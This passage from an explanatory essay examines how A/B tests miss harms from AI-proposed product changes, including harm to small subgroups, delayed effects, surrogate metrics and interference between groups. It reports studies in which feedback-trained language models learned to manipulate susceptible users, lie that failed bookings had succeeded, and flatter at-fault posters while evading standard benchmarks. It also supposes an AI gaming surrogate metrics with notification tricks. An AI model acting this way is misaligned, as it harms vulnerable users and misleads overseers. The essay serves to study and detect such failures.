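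| | Fewest losers | Most losers |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with either version (a) | 60% | 25% |
| Satisfied only with the new version (b) | 5% | 40% |
| Satisfied only with the old version (c) | 0% | 35% |
| Satisfied with neither (d) | 35% | 0% |

An A/B test would give the same result in both cases, even with an unlimited number of users. If p₀ is the satisfied share with the old version and p₁ the share with the new one, the general bounds are

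max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ share worse off ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

Kallus (2022) proves in *What's the Harm?* that these are the tightest bounds possible without further information about the users. He also shows that the company can narrow them by calculating the bounds separately for each kind of user it can distinguish and then averaging the results.

Suppose half of the users are new and half have used the product for years. The new version raises satisfaction from 30% to 50% among new users and lowers it from 90% to 80% among long-standing users. The overall averages are still 60% and 65%. Between 0% and 30% of new users are worse off, as are between 10% and 20% of long-standing users. Averaging these ranges gives 5% to 25% of all users, so the company now knows that the change makes at least 1 user in 20 worse off.

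Kallus applied the method to an experiment with job counselling for unemployed people in France. Slightly more people found work within six months with public counselling than with private, so a government might switch to the public programme. Without data on the participants' characteristics, the switch could have harmed nobody. With those data, the lower bound on the share of people harmed was above zero even after allowing for sampling error, so some people who would have found work with private counselling would not find it with public counselling.

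The government can't use this method to identify those people, because each participant was in only one programme. It can only identify kinds of people who do worse on average. The share also counts someone who slightly preferred the old start screen the same as someone who lost a job opportunity. A company shouldn't reject every change that leaves some people worse off, since almost any change annoys somebody, but it should find out how those people are worse off.

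### What subgroup analysis can find

In a *subgroup analysis*, the company compares the two versions separately for a particular kind of user. Suppose 1% of the app's users use a screen reader, software that reads the display aloud for blind people. Suppose also that the AI wrote the new start screen without labelling the buttons, and the share of these users who return falls from 40% to 36%.

Across all users, the share who return falls by only 0.04 percentage points, or 0.4 standard errors, so the company would almost certainly miss it. Among the 5,000 screen-reader users in each group, the fall is about four standard errors, and the test would detect it about 98% of the time. If only 0.1% of users had a screen reader, each group would include 500 of them, and the chance of detecting the fall would drop to 25%.

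This works only if the company thought of screen readers and recorded who uses one. It could instead check every group in its data, but then some groups would show a decline by chance. With 20 groups, a significance threshold of 0.25% for each keeps the overall risk of a false alarm to about 5%, but lowers the chance of detecting the harm to the 5,000 screen-reader users from 98% to about 86%. Groups defined by combinations of characteristics quickly become too small to analyse. Ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 combinations, with an average of fewer than 500 people per combination in each of the app's test groups.

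The database may have no field that identifies the people most at risk from a chatbot, such as someone going through a divorce or at the start of a manic episode they haven't recognised. A company could try to infer vulnerability from conversations, as Sharma and colleagues did, but it should use conversations from before the test. If the new version encourages people to talk about their problems, more users in the treatment group will seem vulnerable. Those users may be doing better on average than the users who seem vulnerable in the control group, which would make the new version look safer than it is.

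Labelling users as vulnerable so that a company can check on them also creates a risk, because an AI system could use the labels to treat those users differently.

### Models that learn to target the susceptible

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment on this risk. The researchers trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to get positive feedback from simulated users. In one setting, the model played a therapist. Some users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs again, and gave good ratings if the model encouraged it. The others gave good ratings for sound advice.

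When only 2% of the users rewarded encouragement, the model still learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged them, while continuing to give the other users appropriate advice. In the main version of the experiment, the descriptions hinted that these users were gullible or overly dependent on the therapist, but Williams and colleagues report that they found the same result without that hint.

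An A/B test based on approval could favour such a model. Suppose the model raises approval from 40% to 90% among 2% of users and changes nothing for everyone else. Average approval rises by 1 percentage point, which is about ten standard errors in a test with 500,000 users per group. The company would see a clear improvement, and no decline on any guardrail among the other 98% of users.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't reveal the problem in the model trained with users of whom 2% were susceptible, probably because the test questions didn't contain the cues that triggered the behaviour. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the behaviour in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75% of the data. Having another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more, but not reliably. In a booking service, this filtering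 stopped the model from lying that a failed booking had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

Williams and colleagues simulated the users in these experiments and chose settings where they expected trouble. The experiments therefore show that training on feedback can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it does so in real products.

Later work suggests that the outcome depends on what the model knows about each user. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, also trained a small model on the reactions of simulated users, and varied the share of those users who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then tested the model on 1,000 posts from the Reddit forum about personal conflicts, half of them written by people its members had judged to be at fault.

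The original model endorsed 34% of the posters who were at fault. This figure rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for every additional 10 points in the share of training users who wanted validation. The model became more likely to endorse posters in general, including those not at fault, but it could still tell the two groups apart as well as before. Asking it to be honest barely helped. In the models trained with a substantial share of users who wanted validation, endorsement of at-fault posters rose by about 13 points when the posters made no request and by about 11 points when they asked for honesty.

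When the model could see during training what each user wanted, it mostly targeted particular users, as in the 2024 experiment. After training, it endorsed at least 96% of the at-fault posters who asked for validation, and it endorsed other at-fault posters less often than before.

One of these two outcomes is much harder to detect in a live test. If endorsement of people who are at fault rises from 34% to 47% for everyone, a company can detect it with about 220 such people per group. If it rises from 34% to 96% for 2% of people and stays the same for the rest, the company needs about 24,000 per group. A product that remembers earlier conversations gives the model more information about who wants validation, so harm concentrated in a small group may be more likely.

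Zhang, Xie and their co-authors found that standard benchmarks missed the change in their models too. They also checked six publicly available models that other teams had trained for empathy. When posters who were at fault asked for honesty, five of the six endorsed them more often than the models they were built from did. This comparison is weaker evidence, because those models differ from their originals in several ways. The team had also registered a prediction about two of the models in advance, and it came true for only one.

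### Incident reports

User reports can reveal harms that the company never thought to measure, and a few reports can be enough to link a new kind of harm to a change. Suppose 1% of users have the new version, and three people report a problem that nobody has reported before. If the version made no difference, the chance that all three had the new one would be one in a million. If half of users had the new version, the chance would be one in eight. The software should attach the version to each report automatically, since users don't know which one they have.

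The calculation is misleading if staff search thousands of old complaints for a pattern, because some patterns will appear by chance. But a single credible report of serious harm is a good reason to pause a test and investigate, whatever the statistical result.

User reports work best for harms that people recognise, such as an order they didn't place. In the data from Claude, people who seemed to have adopted false beliefs because of a conversation gave it a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were lower than average when a conversation contained signs that the user regretted an action. A company that relied on complaints would therefore hear more about embarrassing messages than about false beliefs.

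### Tests on vulnerable-user scenarios

Before a launch, a company can also run a behavioural evaluation on written scenarios in which the user is vulnerable. At the rate OpenAI reports, a live test would need about 1.4 million users per group to include 1,000 with signs of psychosis or mania. With written scenarios, the company can get 1,000 relevant replies without exposing anyone to harm.

OpenAI used automated graders to measure how often replies followed its guidelines in more than 1,000 difficult conversations on each of three subjects. It separately estimated how much failures fell in live use.

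| Subject | Earlier GPT-5 | Updated GPT-5 | Fall in failures on the test | Estimated fall in live use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar problems | 27% | 92% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% | 97% | 94% | 80% |

Both kinds of evidence indicate that the update helped, but the test scores may exaggerate the gain for mental health and emotional reliance. According to an addendum to its GPT-5 safety documentation, OpenAI built the new tests for these two subjects around cases that its existing models handled badly. An update that failed just as often, but in different conversations, would also score better on such a test. A company can avoid this bias by choosing some scenarios without looking at how the current model handles them.

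To catch the kind of targeting Williams and colleagues found, the company should write scenarios in pairs that differ only in the user's background. For example, both users might ask whether to stop taking medication, but one mentions a supportive family and the other says that only the chatbot understands. If the chatbot is careful with one and encouraging with the other, the difference shows up in a few dozen pairs, though it might not be visible in the average of a live test. Scenarios only cover the kinds of vulnerability their writers thought of, so the company should also base new scenarios on real incidents.

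### Pooling across experiments

A company that runs many A/B tests can combine the rare cases from all of them. The app needs 17 million users per group to detect a 10% rise in fraud, but it has only 500,000 per group. If it runs one test a week with a new random split each time, 34 tests give it 17 million user-weeks per group, which is enough to detect whether the AI's changes raise fraud by 10% on average. The same people can take part every week because each new split is independent of the last.

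This requires the company to define and record fraud the same way in every test, including tests of changes that seem unrelated to fraud. To judge the AI's proposals as a whole, the company should also include the tests of changes it rejected. It should analyse the launched changes separately to find out what they did to users.

Pooling is more reliable than watching the total number of cases over time. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion became more common in Claude's user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. They couldn't tell whether the cause was new models, different users or a greater willingness to discuss personal problems. In a pooled comparison, both groups come from the same population and use the product in the same weeks, so such trends affect them equally.

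The pooled result is an average, so a few harmful changes can go unnoticed among many harmless ones. If 3 of the 34 changes each raise fraud by 40% and the rest have no effect on it, the average rise is only 3.5%, which the company would probably not detect in the pooled data. The company can group the tests by what the AI changed, such as the choice of sellers or the layout of the screen. If only five tests changed the choice of sellers and all three harmful changes were among them, the average rise in that group would be 24%, and the company would have about a 72% chance of detecting it.

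## Harm that appears after the test has ended

A test can have enough users and sensible metrics and still miss harm that appears after it ends. Users may slowly tire of an app's new start screen or come to depend on it. The screen may cause a loss too small to notice until a hundred other launches have added to it. Its code may contain a fault that has no effect until a certain date or until an attacker finds it.

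### Users who learn or tire

Suppose the AI adds more ads to the start screen. In the first week, people click on more ads because there are more of them. Over the following months, some people find that the ads are rarely useful and stop looking at them. The company could keep the test running to measure this, but ad clicks also change with the season and with other updates, and those changes can be larger than the effect of people learning to ignore the ads.

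Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe how Google separated what users learn from their immediate reaction. On any given day, they compared people who got the same version of the search page but had got different versions in the past. With made-up numbers, the same design for the app looks like this:

| Group | Screen until yesterday | Screen today | Ad clicks per 100 visits today |
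|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Old | Old | 10.0 |
| Newly exposed | Old | New | 13.0 |
| Long exposed | New | New | 11.5 |

The long-exposed group contains the same people for months. The newly exposed group contains different people every day, whom the software picks at random from a large pool that otherwise gets the old screen. The effects are then

immediate effect = 13.0 − 10.0 = 3.0

learned effect = 11.5 − 13.0 = −1.5

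and the total effect is their sum, 1.5 clicks. Because both exposed groups have the same screen on the same day, a holiday or an unrelated update affects them about equally and hardly changes the learned effect. A one-week test would find a gain of nearly 3 clicks, about twice the gain that lasts.

Google also used a simpler design, in which it gave both groups the same version after a long test and measured the remaining difference. This design requires no daily reassignment, but it gives no result until the treatment ends, often after several months.

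The daily design suits ads better than it suits a new start screen. Few people notice one extra ad on one day, but someone who suddenly gets an unfamiliar screen may be confused or curious, and the measured immediate effect would include that reaction.

Google found strong learned effects on smartphones and cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and his co-authors, who worked on Google's search ads, report that the reduction was good for both users and the business.

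In ten of Google's ad experiments, users' willingness to click changed quickly at first and then more slowly, approaching a new level along a roughly exponential curve. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that when social media sites change how they rank posts, the effect on the number of daily users can also build gradually, reaching half its long-run size after about a month. If the effect starts at zero and follows an exponential curve, it reaches 1 − 2^(−7/30), or about 15%, of its final size by the end of a one-week test, and its average over the week is only about 8% of that final size. A company would need about 170 times as many users to detect that average as to detect the full effect.

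### Pandora's 21-month test

The music service Pandora measured how slowly people react to ads. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, which Pandora ran on almost 35 million listeners between June 2014 and April 2016. Pandora varied the number of ad breaks per hour and the number of ads per break, and kept each listener in the same group throughout.

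Playing 1% more ads reduced listening time by about 0.02% after the first month or so, and by 0.07% by the end of the test. The effect grew for a year and settled after 12 to 15 months, so a one-month test would have underestimated it by a factor of about three.

Only about 18% of the final loss came from people listening for less time on the days they used Pandora. The rest came from people who listened on fewer days or had stopped. A guardrail metric for the length of a visit would therefore have missed most of the harm, even in a long test.

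Pandora could still have counted the change as a success. One extra ad per hour meant about 28% more ads than the control group heard and reduced listening by about 2%, so the total number of ads played would rise by roughly 25%. The long test measured the harm to listeners much better than a short one would have, but someone at the company still had to decide how much that harm mattered.

Gains and losses can also appear at different speeds. More ads led more people to pay for Pandora's ad-free version. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* reports on a later experiment with more than seven million Pandora users, in which the effect on subscriptions settled in less than six months but the effect on listening took more than a year. A company that stopped the test after six months would have measured most of the gain in subscriptions but only part of the loss in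 listening.

### Results that change direction

The loss at Pandora grew over time, but in other cases a change that looked harmful at first turned out to be beneficial, or the reverse. For more than a year, Facebook sent an experimental group only the more relevant notifications. According to Sigerson and colleagues, the group's time on Facebook fell at first but was higher than the control group's after a year. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes two similar cases.

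| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sends fewer notifications | Time spent falls | Time spent is higher after a year |
| Facebook stops using some measures of post quality, including ones that detect clickbait | People view about 0.4% more posts after a month | People are less active after two years |
| YouTube recommends fewer "trashy" videos | Watch time is 0.5% lower after three weeks | Watch time is higher after three months |

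An AI that learned from one-week tests would probably discard the notification change and the YouTube change and keep the change that let more clickbait through. Its later proposals, based on these results, would then tend towards clickbait and frequent notifications.

Sigerson and colleagues report on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, most of whom thought that the early effects of a product change rarely reverse later. Microsoft couldn't find an experiment in which a significant effect in one direction later became significant in the other. Early gains often shrink without reversing. At Pinterest, adding badges raised the number of daily users by 7% at first and by 2.5% in the long run.

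In a study of 200 A/B tests at Netflix, the launch decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. This offers limited reassurance, because if only 10% of changes deserved a launch, a company that rejected everything would make the right decision 90% of the time. Two months is also much less time than Pandora's listeners took to adjust.

Companies have little evidence about changes that begin badly, because they usually end those tests early. If Facebook had stopped its notification test when time spent fell, nobody would have learned that the fall was temporary.

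### Dependence on a chatbot

People who depend on a chatbot use it more, which may look like success in a short test. Any harm is in the rest of their lives. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for such harm by asking 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The team, which included OpenAI staff, randomly assigned each person to use text or one of two kinds of voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

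| Comparison | Randomly assigned? | Result after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Voice or text | Yes | Voice users were slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot |
| Personal topics or free choice | Yes | People given personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent |
| More or less time per day | No | Heavier users were lonelier, more dependent and spent less time with other people |

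Participants who used a chatbot more each day were lonelier, whatever the kind of chatbot or topic, but this doesn't show that heavy use caused the loneliness. Lonely people may talk to chatbots more. Loneliness also fell slightly across all participants, but they all used a chatbot, so we can't tell whether it would have fallen anyway.

Even the randomised results need some caution. Fang and colleagues adjusted them for the time people spent with the chatbot, and people with a voice version spent longer. This adjustment can remove part of the effect or introduce a bias, as can adjusting a shopping test for the number of products viewed. The average participant used the chatbot for only 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the study required, so the randomised comparisons provide little evidence about people who talk to one for hours.

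A *deactivation experiment* takes a product away from people who already use it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services. Most participants used AI mainly for productivity, and only 3% of the conversations the team collected were about relationships or personal reflection.

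Those who gave up AI for two weeks became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the others. They also met more people in person, and the difference in daily social contact grew during the experiment. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked an AI. The two groups spent about the same amount of time working.

Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered a final survey. This may not be a lasting effect of the two-week break, because the people who had taken the longer break said they were still using AI less. Their ChatGPT records also showed less use, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

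This is better evidence of cause than the correlation with daily use, but the effect is small and uncertain. Zhao and colleagues found no significant effect on mood or on broader measures of well-being. They designed the study to detect effects of at least 0.3 standard deviations, so the winner's curse may have inflated an estimate of 0.10. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the end of the main study, compared with 14% of the two-week group. Adjusting for the dropouts gave similar results, but no adjustment can fully replace the missing answers. The participants also knew how long they had gone without AI, which may have influenced their answers.

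Both studies measured well-being with surveys. Product logs would have shown how many messages people sent but not whether they were lonely. If someone asks ChatGPT for a recipe instead of calling his mother, the log records the message but not that it replaced a call.

In an ordinary A/B test of a chatbot update, both groups still have a chatbot, so the test doesn't measure the effect of giving up AI altogether. To detect a difference in loneliness of 0.10 standard deviations with a single survey, a company would need about 16/0.10², or 1,600, answers per group. If the update had a tenth of the effect of giving up AI, or 0.01 standard deviations, the company would need about 160,000 per group. Surveying the same people several times would reduce these numbers, but a company is still unlikely to detect the effect of any one update on loneliness.

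### Small losses that add up

Suppose the company launches 100 changes to the app, each of which lowers the share of users who return by a relative 0.1%. The first change lowers it from 40% to 39.96%. With 500,000 users per group, the chance of a significant decline is only about 6%, and the company would need 24 million users per group to detect the loss reliably. A non-inferiority test with a 1% margin would correctly pass each change about 98% of the time, because each loss is well within the margin.

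If the losses multiply, the share that remains after 100 launches is

0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905

so the company has lost about 9.5% of its returning users. The share who return has fallen from 40% to 36.2%, or by about 38,000 people a week. An AI system that tested 100 changes a week and launched one in ten could cause this in ten weeks.

Small effects don't always add up like this. If each change raised or lowered retention by 0.1% at random, 100 changes would typically move it by only about 1% in total. The harm builds up when the changes consistently lower retention, which can happen when the AI has learned that slightly more intrusive screens sell more. Each change then raises purchases noticeably but lowers retention too little to fail the guardrail.

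The company can look for such a tilt by pooling the original tests, as it can for rare harm. Across 100 tests of this size, an average loss of 0.1% would be about four standard errors from zero. Pooling needs no new data, but it misses losses that start after a test ends. If users take months to tire of each change, the pooled estimate of the loss will also be too small.

### Faults that wait for a trigger

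Suppose the AI rewrites the app's loyalty scheme, and the new code deletes points on 31 December that customers should have kept. If the company tests the code for a week in March, every customer has the same number of points with either version. In the earlier notation, Yᵢ(1) equals Yᵢ(0) for every user that week. The average effect is exactly zero, so adding more users to the test would not reveal the error.

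A security flaw can be just as hard to detect. Suppose the new code lets an attacker read customers' addresses, and the chance that someone finds the flaw is 2% in any given week. There is a 98% chance that no one finds it during a one-week test, but a 65% chance that someone finds it within a year. Even an attack during the test might not produce a difference between the groups, because an attacker who gets in through the treatment group's version could copy the whole customer database, including the control group's addresses.

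The rule of three doesn't help here, because it assumes that users are harmed independently of one another. A single attack or date can harm all users at once, so 500,000 unharmed users in March provide little more evidence than one unharmed user.

This risk also grows with the number of launches. If each launch has a 1% chance of containing such a fault, the chance that at least one of 100 launches contains one is 63%. By the time a fault appears, other code may rely on the faulty part, and staff may have trouble finding which launch caused it.

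The company has to look for these faults in the code itself, for example with a security review or by setting the clock forward on test accounts. An A/B test adds almost nothing to those checks, and staff may wrongly treat a good result as evidence that the code is safe.

### Keeping some people on the old version

A *long-term holdout* is a group that stays on the old version for months after everyone else has changed. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis explains that companies such as Facebook keep these groups to measure the combined effect of many changes over time. Collis used Facebook's holdout groups to study the effect of ads over nine years. Cunningham and colleagues write that some companies also use holdouts to set team goals, typically over 6 to 12 months.

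A holdout works well for detecting small losses that add up over many launches. Suppose the app keeps 5% of its users, or 50,000 people, on the old version, and every launch lowers retention by 0.1%. After about 16 launches, a comparison with the other 950,000 users has an 80% chance of detecting the loss. After 100 launches, the difference is about 17 standard errors, and even a 1% holdout would be large enough to detect it.

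Keeping some customers on the old version for a year, as a holdout, means that engineers have to maintain that version and those customers miss any real improvements. The company must still give them security fixes, so even the old version will change somewhat over the year. A holdout also does little to prevent harm from faults that appear only under certain conditions, such as on a particular date. If a change erases loyalty points on 31 December, the company will know what went wrong because the 5% of customers in the holdout still have their points, but the other 95% will already have lost theirs.

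People who stop using the app can distort the result. Suppose a group has 500 heavy users, who visit six days a week, and 500 light users, who visit once. The average is 3.5 days. If the new version drives away 200 light users, the average among those who remain rises to about 4.1 days, which looks like an 18% improvement. If the company instead divides by all 1,000 people it assigned to the group, counting those who left as zero, the average falls to 3.3. Counting them as zero works for visits and purchases but not for a survey about loneliness, because someone who left may be lonely.

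*Contamination* happens when people in one group encounter the other group's version. For example, someone in the holdout may use the new version on a family member's tablet. Pandora's experiment changed the ads only in its mobile apps, which accounted for about 80% of listening, so people who also listened elsewhere got a weaker treatment than planned. If a fifth of the app's holdout effectively got the new version, a true loss of 9.5% would be measured as about 7.6%.

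A shared recommendation model that learns from users of the new version also contaminates a holdout. But Sigerson and colleagues warn that if the data is separated, a model trained only on a small group may behave differently from the one the company would use after a full launch.

A holdout that covers 100 launches can't show which of them caused the harm. A company could keep a second holdout group that gets the engineers' changes but not the AI's. This would show whether the AI's proposals were responsible, although that group would become harder to maintain as engineers built on code the AI had written. If the system kept launching ten changes a week, it would have launched 520 by the time a one-year holdout ended.

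### Predicting the long run from the first week

To avoid that delay, a company can try to predict the long-term result from short-term data. In 2019 Susan Athey and her co-authors proposed a *surrogate index*, which combines many short-term measures into a prediction of a long-term outcome. For the app, it would work as follows:

1. The company takes old records that include both users' first-week behaviour and whether they were still using the app six months later.
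2. It fits a model that predicts the six-month outcome from the first week.
3. It runs a one-week test and uses the model to predict the outcome for each user.
4. It subtracts the control group's average prediction from the treatment group's.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out what this method assumes. The company must assign users at random, and the relation between first-week behaviour and the long-term outcome must be the same in the old records and the new test. The *surrogacy assumption* is harder to satisfy. Among people with the same background and first-week behaviour, knowing which version someone got must not improve the prediction of the long-term outcome. This means the change must affect that outcome only through what the company measured in the first week.

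Suppose 80% of people who visit on at least three days in their first week still use the app after six months, compared with 40% of the others. The AI changes a free trial so that it turns into a paid subscription after 30 days, with a notice that is easy to miss. During the first week, half of the users in each group visit on at least three days. The index therefore predicts that 60% of both groups will stay:

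0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60%

On day 30, the unexpected charge drives away one in ten of the people who would have stayed, and only 54% of the treatment group remain. The index predicted no effect because the harm didn't come from changes in first-week behaviour. Adding more measures from that week wouldn't help, so the company would have to wait until after the charge to measure the harm.

An index can also fail because of a hidden common cause. For example, people with a lot of free time may visit often in their first week and also stay longer. Suppose the AI sends more notifications, which raises the share who visit on at least three days from 50% to 55%. The index predicts that the share who stay will rise from 60% to 62%. But notifications don't give anyone more free time, so much of that gain may never come, and they may annoy some people into leaving. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental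 Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) notes that a change can raise short-term engagement while lowering long-term retention, which is known as the *surrogate paradox*.

Old records can be misleading. When Goli and colleagues estimated the effects of Pandora's ads from ordinary variation between listeners instead of from the experiment, some estimates had the wrong sign. They suggested that more ads would reduce paid subscriptions, but in the experiment, more ads increased them.

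An estimate from a surrogate index can also look more precise than it is. The index's predictions usually vary less between users than the real outcomes do, which narrows the confidence interval. The interval doesn't account for the possibility that the surrogacy assumption is false.

The experts at the workshop generally preferred indices that a company learns from past experiments, but few companies have run enough long experiments to do this. Simply comparing short-term and long-term effects across those experiments also gives a biased result. If the random split happens to put more keen users in the treatment group, both effects will look too large, so they will seem related even if none of the changes did anything. One remedy is to split each experiment's users randomly into two halves, then measure the short-term effect in one half and the long-term effect in the other.

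Many of the experts thought that the short-term version of the long-term metric was often about as useful as a complicated index, and easier to explain. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023), the study of Netflix's tests, argues that the extra tests a company can run in shorter cycles are worth the loss in reliability. That argument is reasonable when a mistake would mainly mean missing an improvement, but weaker when a mistaken launch could make many people dependent on a product or expose their data.

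An AI that proposes changes can make any of these predictions less reliable. One expert at the workshop warned about teams that find a link between use after 7 days and use after 60 days, then raise the 7-day figure by sending a notification every 7 days. The notification brings people back on the day use is measured, but 7-day use then no longer predicts 60-day use. An AI that searches for whatever raises the index may find many such tricks, and each would look like a long-term gain.

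The company can check the index only by running some tests long enough to see the real outcome. Teams tend to reserve long tests for important changes and to end tests early when the effects are large, so the results may not apply to the AI's typical proposals. The company could instead choose a few of the AI's launches at random and keep a control group for each one for six months. It could do the same with a few proposals that looked slightly harmful in the first week but carried no serious risk, since some of them might turn out like Facebook's quieter notifications.

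## Harm to people outside the treatment group

Keeping a control group for six months helps only if the change has no effect on the people in it. The notation for a user's two possible outcomes, Yᵢ(1) and Yᵢ(0), includes only that user's own assignment, in the brackets. As Wang explains in *The Design of A/B Tests in an Online Marketplace*, eBay normally assumes that customers behave independently of each other's assignments, because this lets it extrapolate from a test to a launch for everyone. If one user's assignment changes another user's outcome (*interference*), the difference between the groups no longer equals the effect of a launch.

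### A market with 1,000 items

Suppose 1,000 discounted items go on sale in the app each day, and all of them sell. With the old start screen, two equal groups of users would get 500 each. The company now gives one group a new screen that makes its users 20% likelier to get an item than the others:

treatment group = 1,000 × 1.2 / 2.2 ≈ 545 items

control group = 1,000 × 1 / 2.2 ≈ 455 items

The test measures a gain of 20%, but a full launch adds nothing, because everyone then has the same advantage and the app still sells 1,000 items a day. The treatment group's 45 extra sales are ones the control group lost. This loss leaves the control group 9% worse off than before the test, and it makes the new screen look better because the control group is the baseline.

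Adding users to the test would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong number. A ramp-up doesn't help either, because users with the new screen get 20% more items per person whether they make up 1% of all users or half. A long-term holdout has the same fault. If 95% of users have the new screen, the other 5% still get fewer items per person, so the company would conclude that the launch is still increasing sales. An AI system that learns from these results might propose more ways to reach the items first. The app would still sell 1,000 items a day after ten such launches, each with a measured gain of 20%.

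### Harm that cancels out

Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization*, use a simple model of interference:

Yᵢ = α + βZᵢ + γρᵢ + noise

Here Zᵢ is 1 if user i has the new version and 0 otherwise, and ρᵢ is the share with the new version among the people who can affect user i. β is the effect of a user's own version, and γ is the effect of everyone else's. In an ordinary test, ρ is about the same in both groups, so γρ cancels when the analyst subtracts one group's average outcome from the other's. The test therefore measures β, but a full launch changes the average outcome by β + γ.

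In the market, β is a gain and γ is a loss of about the same size. If β is zero, the harm can disappear from the comparison. Suppose an app lets users message each other, and each user receives 10 unwanted messages a week. An AI's change leads users in the treatment group to send twice as many unwanted messages. With half of the users in each group, everyone receives about 15, whichever version they have. A guardrail on unwanted messages received would show no difference between the groups, so the change would easily pass a non-inferiority test, but after the launch everyone would receive about 20.

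If β and γ are both harmful, the test measures only part of the harm. For example, a change might add one rude comment a week to what its own users see, and four more to what everyone sees once all users have it. The test would measure one extra comment instead of five.

The two effects can also have opposite signs, and the test can miss the larger one. *Price Experimentation* (Dhaouadi, Johari and colleagues, 2023) shows mathematically that the result of a price test can have the wrong sign for this reason. A company that followed such a result would make less profit than if it had left its prices alone.

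### Interference at eBay and Airbnb

Blake and Coey identified the problem in 2014 in an email marketing experiment at eBay. An email that leads one customer to buy something leaves less for customers in the control group to buy. According to Holtz and colleagues, this study and a later simulation of Airbnb found that ordinary tests in online marketplaces can overstate an effect by up to 100%. With an error of 100%, a true gain of 5% would appear as a gain of 10%.

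Holtz and colleagues, some of whom work at Airbnb, measured interference there by running two kinds of test at once. In March 2019 they divided about 2.6 million homes into *clusters*, groups of homes that the same guests tend to look at. In a quarter of the clusters, they randomly assigned each home a higher or lower fee for guests to pay Airbnb. In the other clusters, every home in a cluster got the same fee change.

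| How Airbnb assigned the fees | Measured effect of the higher fee on bookings per home |
|---|---|
| Home by home | −0.345 |
| Cluster by cluster | −0.277 |

The difference suggests that interference produced about 20% of the first estimate, with an interval from about 11% to 29%. When guests see both fees side by side, some probably switch from the more expensive homes to the cheaper ones. This moves bookings from the treatment group to the control group, which makes the higher fee look more damaging than it would be if every home charged it. The true share is probably above 20%, because guests also compare homes in different clusters.

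Competition for guests is a more likely explanation for the interference between hosts than hosts copying their competitors, because only about 21% of hosts looked at the page of another home in their area in the month before the test.

*Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (Holtz, Lobel and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, describes a second test, of a change closer to what an AI system might propose. Airbnb tried an update to the algorithm that suggests prices to hosts. The update seemed to cause a statistically significant drop in bookings when Airbnb assigned homes individually. The estimated loss was smaller and no longer statistically significant when Airbnb assigned homes in clusters. The difference between the two estimates could be noise, so it is unclear whether the ordinary test would have led Airbnb to reject a harmless update.

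A change can also improve the total by moving harm from one place to another. In *Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference*, Kim, Byun and Jang (2026) simulated a ride-hailing company using data from 3.1 million trips in New York City. The company pays drivers extra to work in certain zones, which can draw them away from neighbouring zones. Total trips may rise while people in areas that already have too few drivers get even fewer rides. In one scenario, 16% of the plans selected using the best estimates alone exceeded the limit on this loss. Only 0.06% did under a more cautious method, which allows for noise and the bias from combining unlike situations. However, the cautious method approved no plan in about a quarter of the runs, and it protects people only if the company knows which zones affect each other.

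### Recommendation models that learn from each other

Two versions of a recommendation model can interfere with each other even if their users don't compete for anything. *BAFF* (2026), a paper on advertising auctions, explains that companies usually train both versions on data from all users. If the new version recommends unfamiliar videos, the old version can learn from viewers' reactions which ones are popular and start recommending them too. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), most of whom work at Google, call the resulting error *symbiosis bias* in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*.

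A test on a large recommendation service appears to have affected people outside the treatment group. The service promoted recently published content in some countries but not in others. People in the control countries also engaged more with recent content if they tended to watch the same things as people in the treatment countries. The model had apparently learned from the treatment countries' data to recommend recent content elsewhere. The evidence isn't conclusive, because it comes from comparing countries before and during the test, and countries with similar tastes may have changed for other reasons.

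Brennan and colleagues also simulated 100 users and 1,000 items with four recommendation methods, including random recommendations. Most of the comparisons were biased. In the worst cases, a method's recommendations seemed almost ten times as successful as they would have been using only its own data. The bias was often lopsided because a method that explores little can benefit from another method's exploration while adding little useful data itself.

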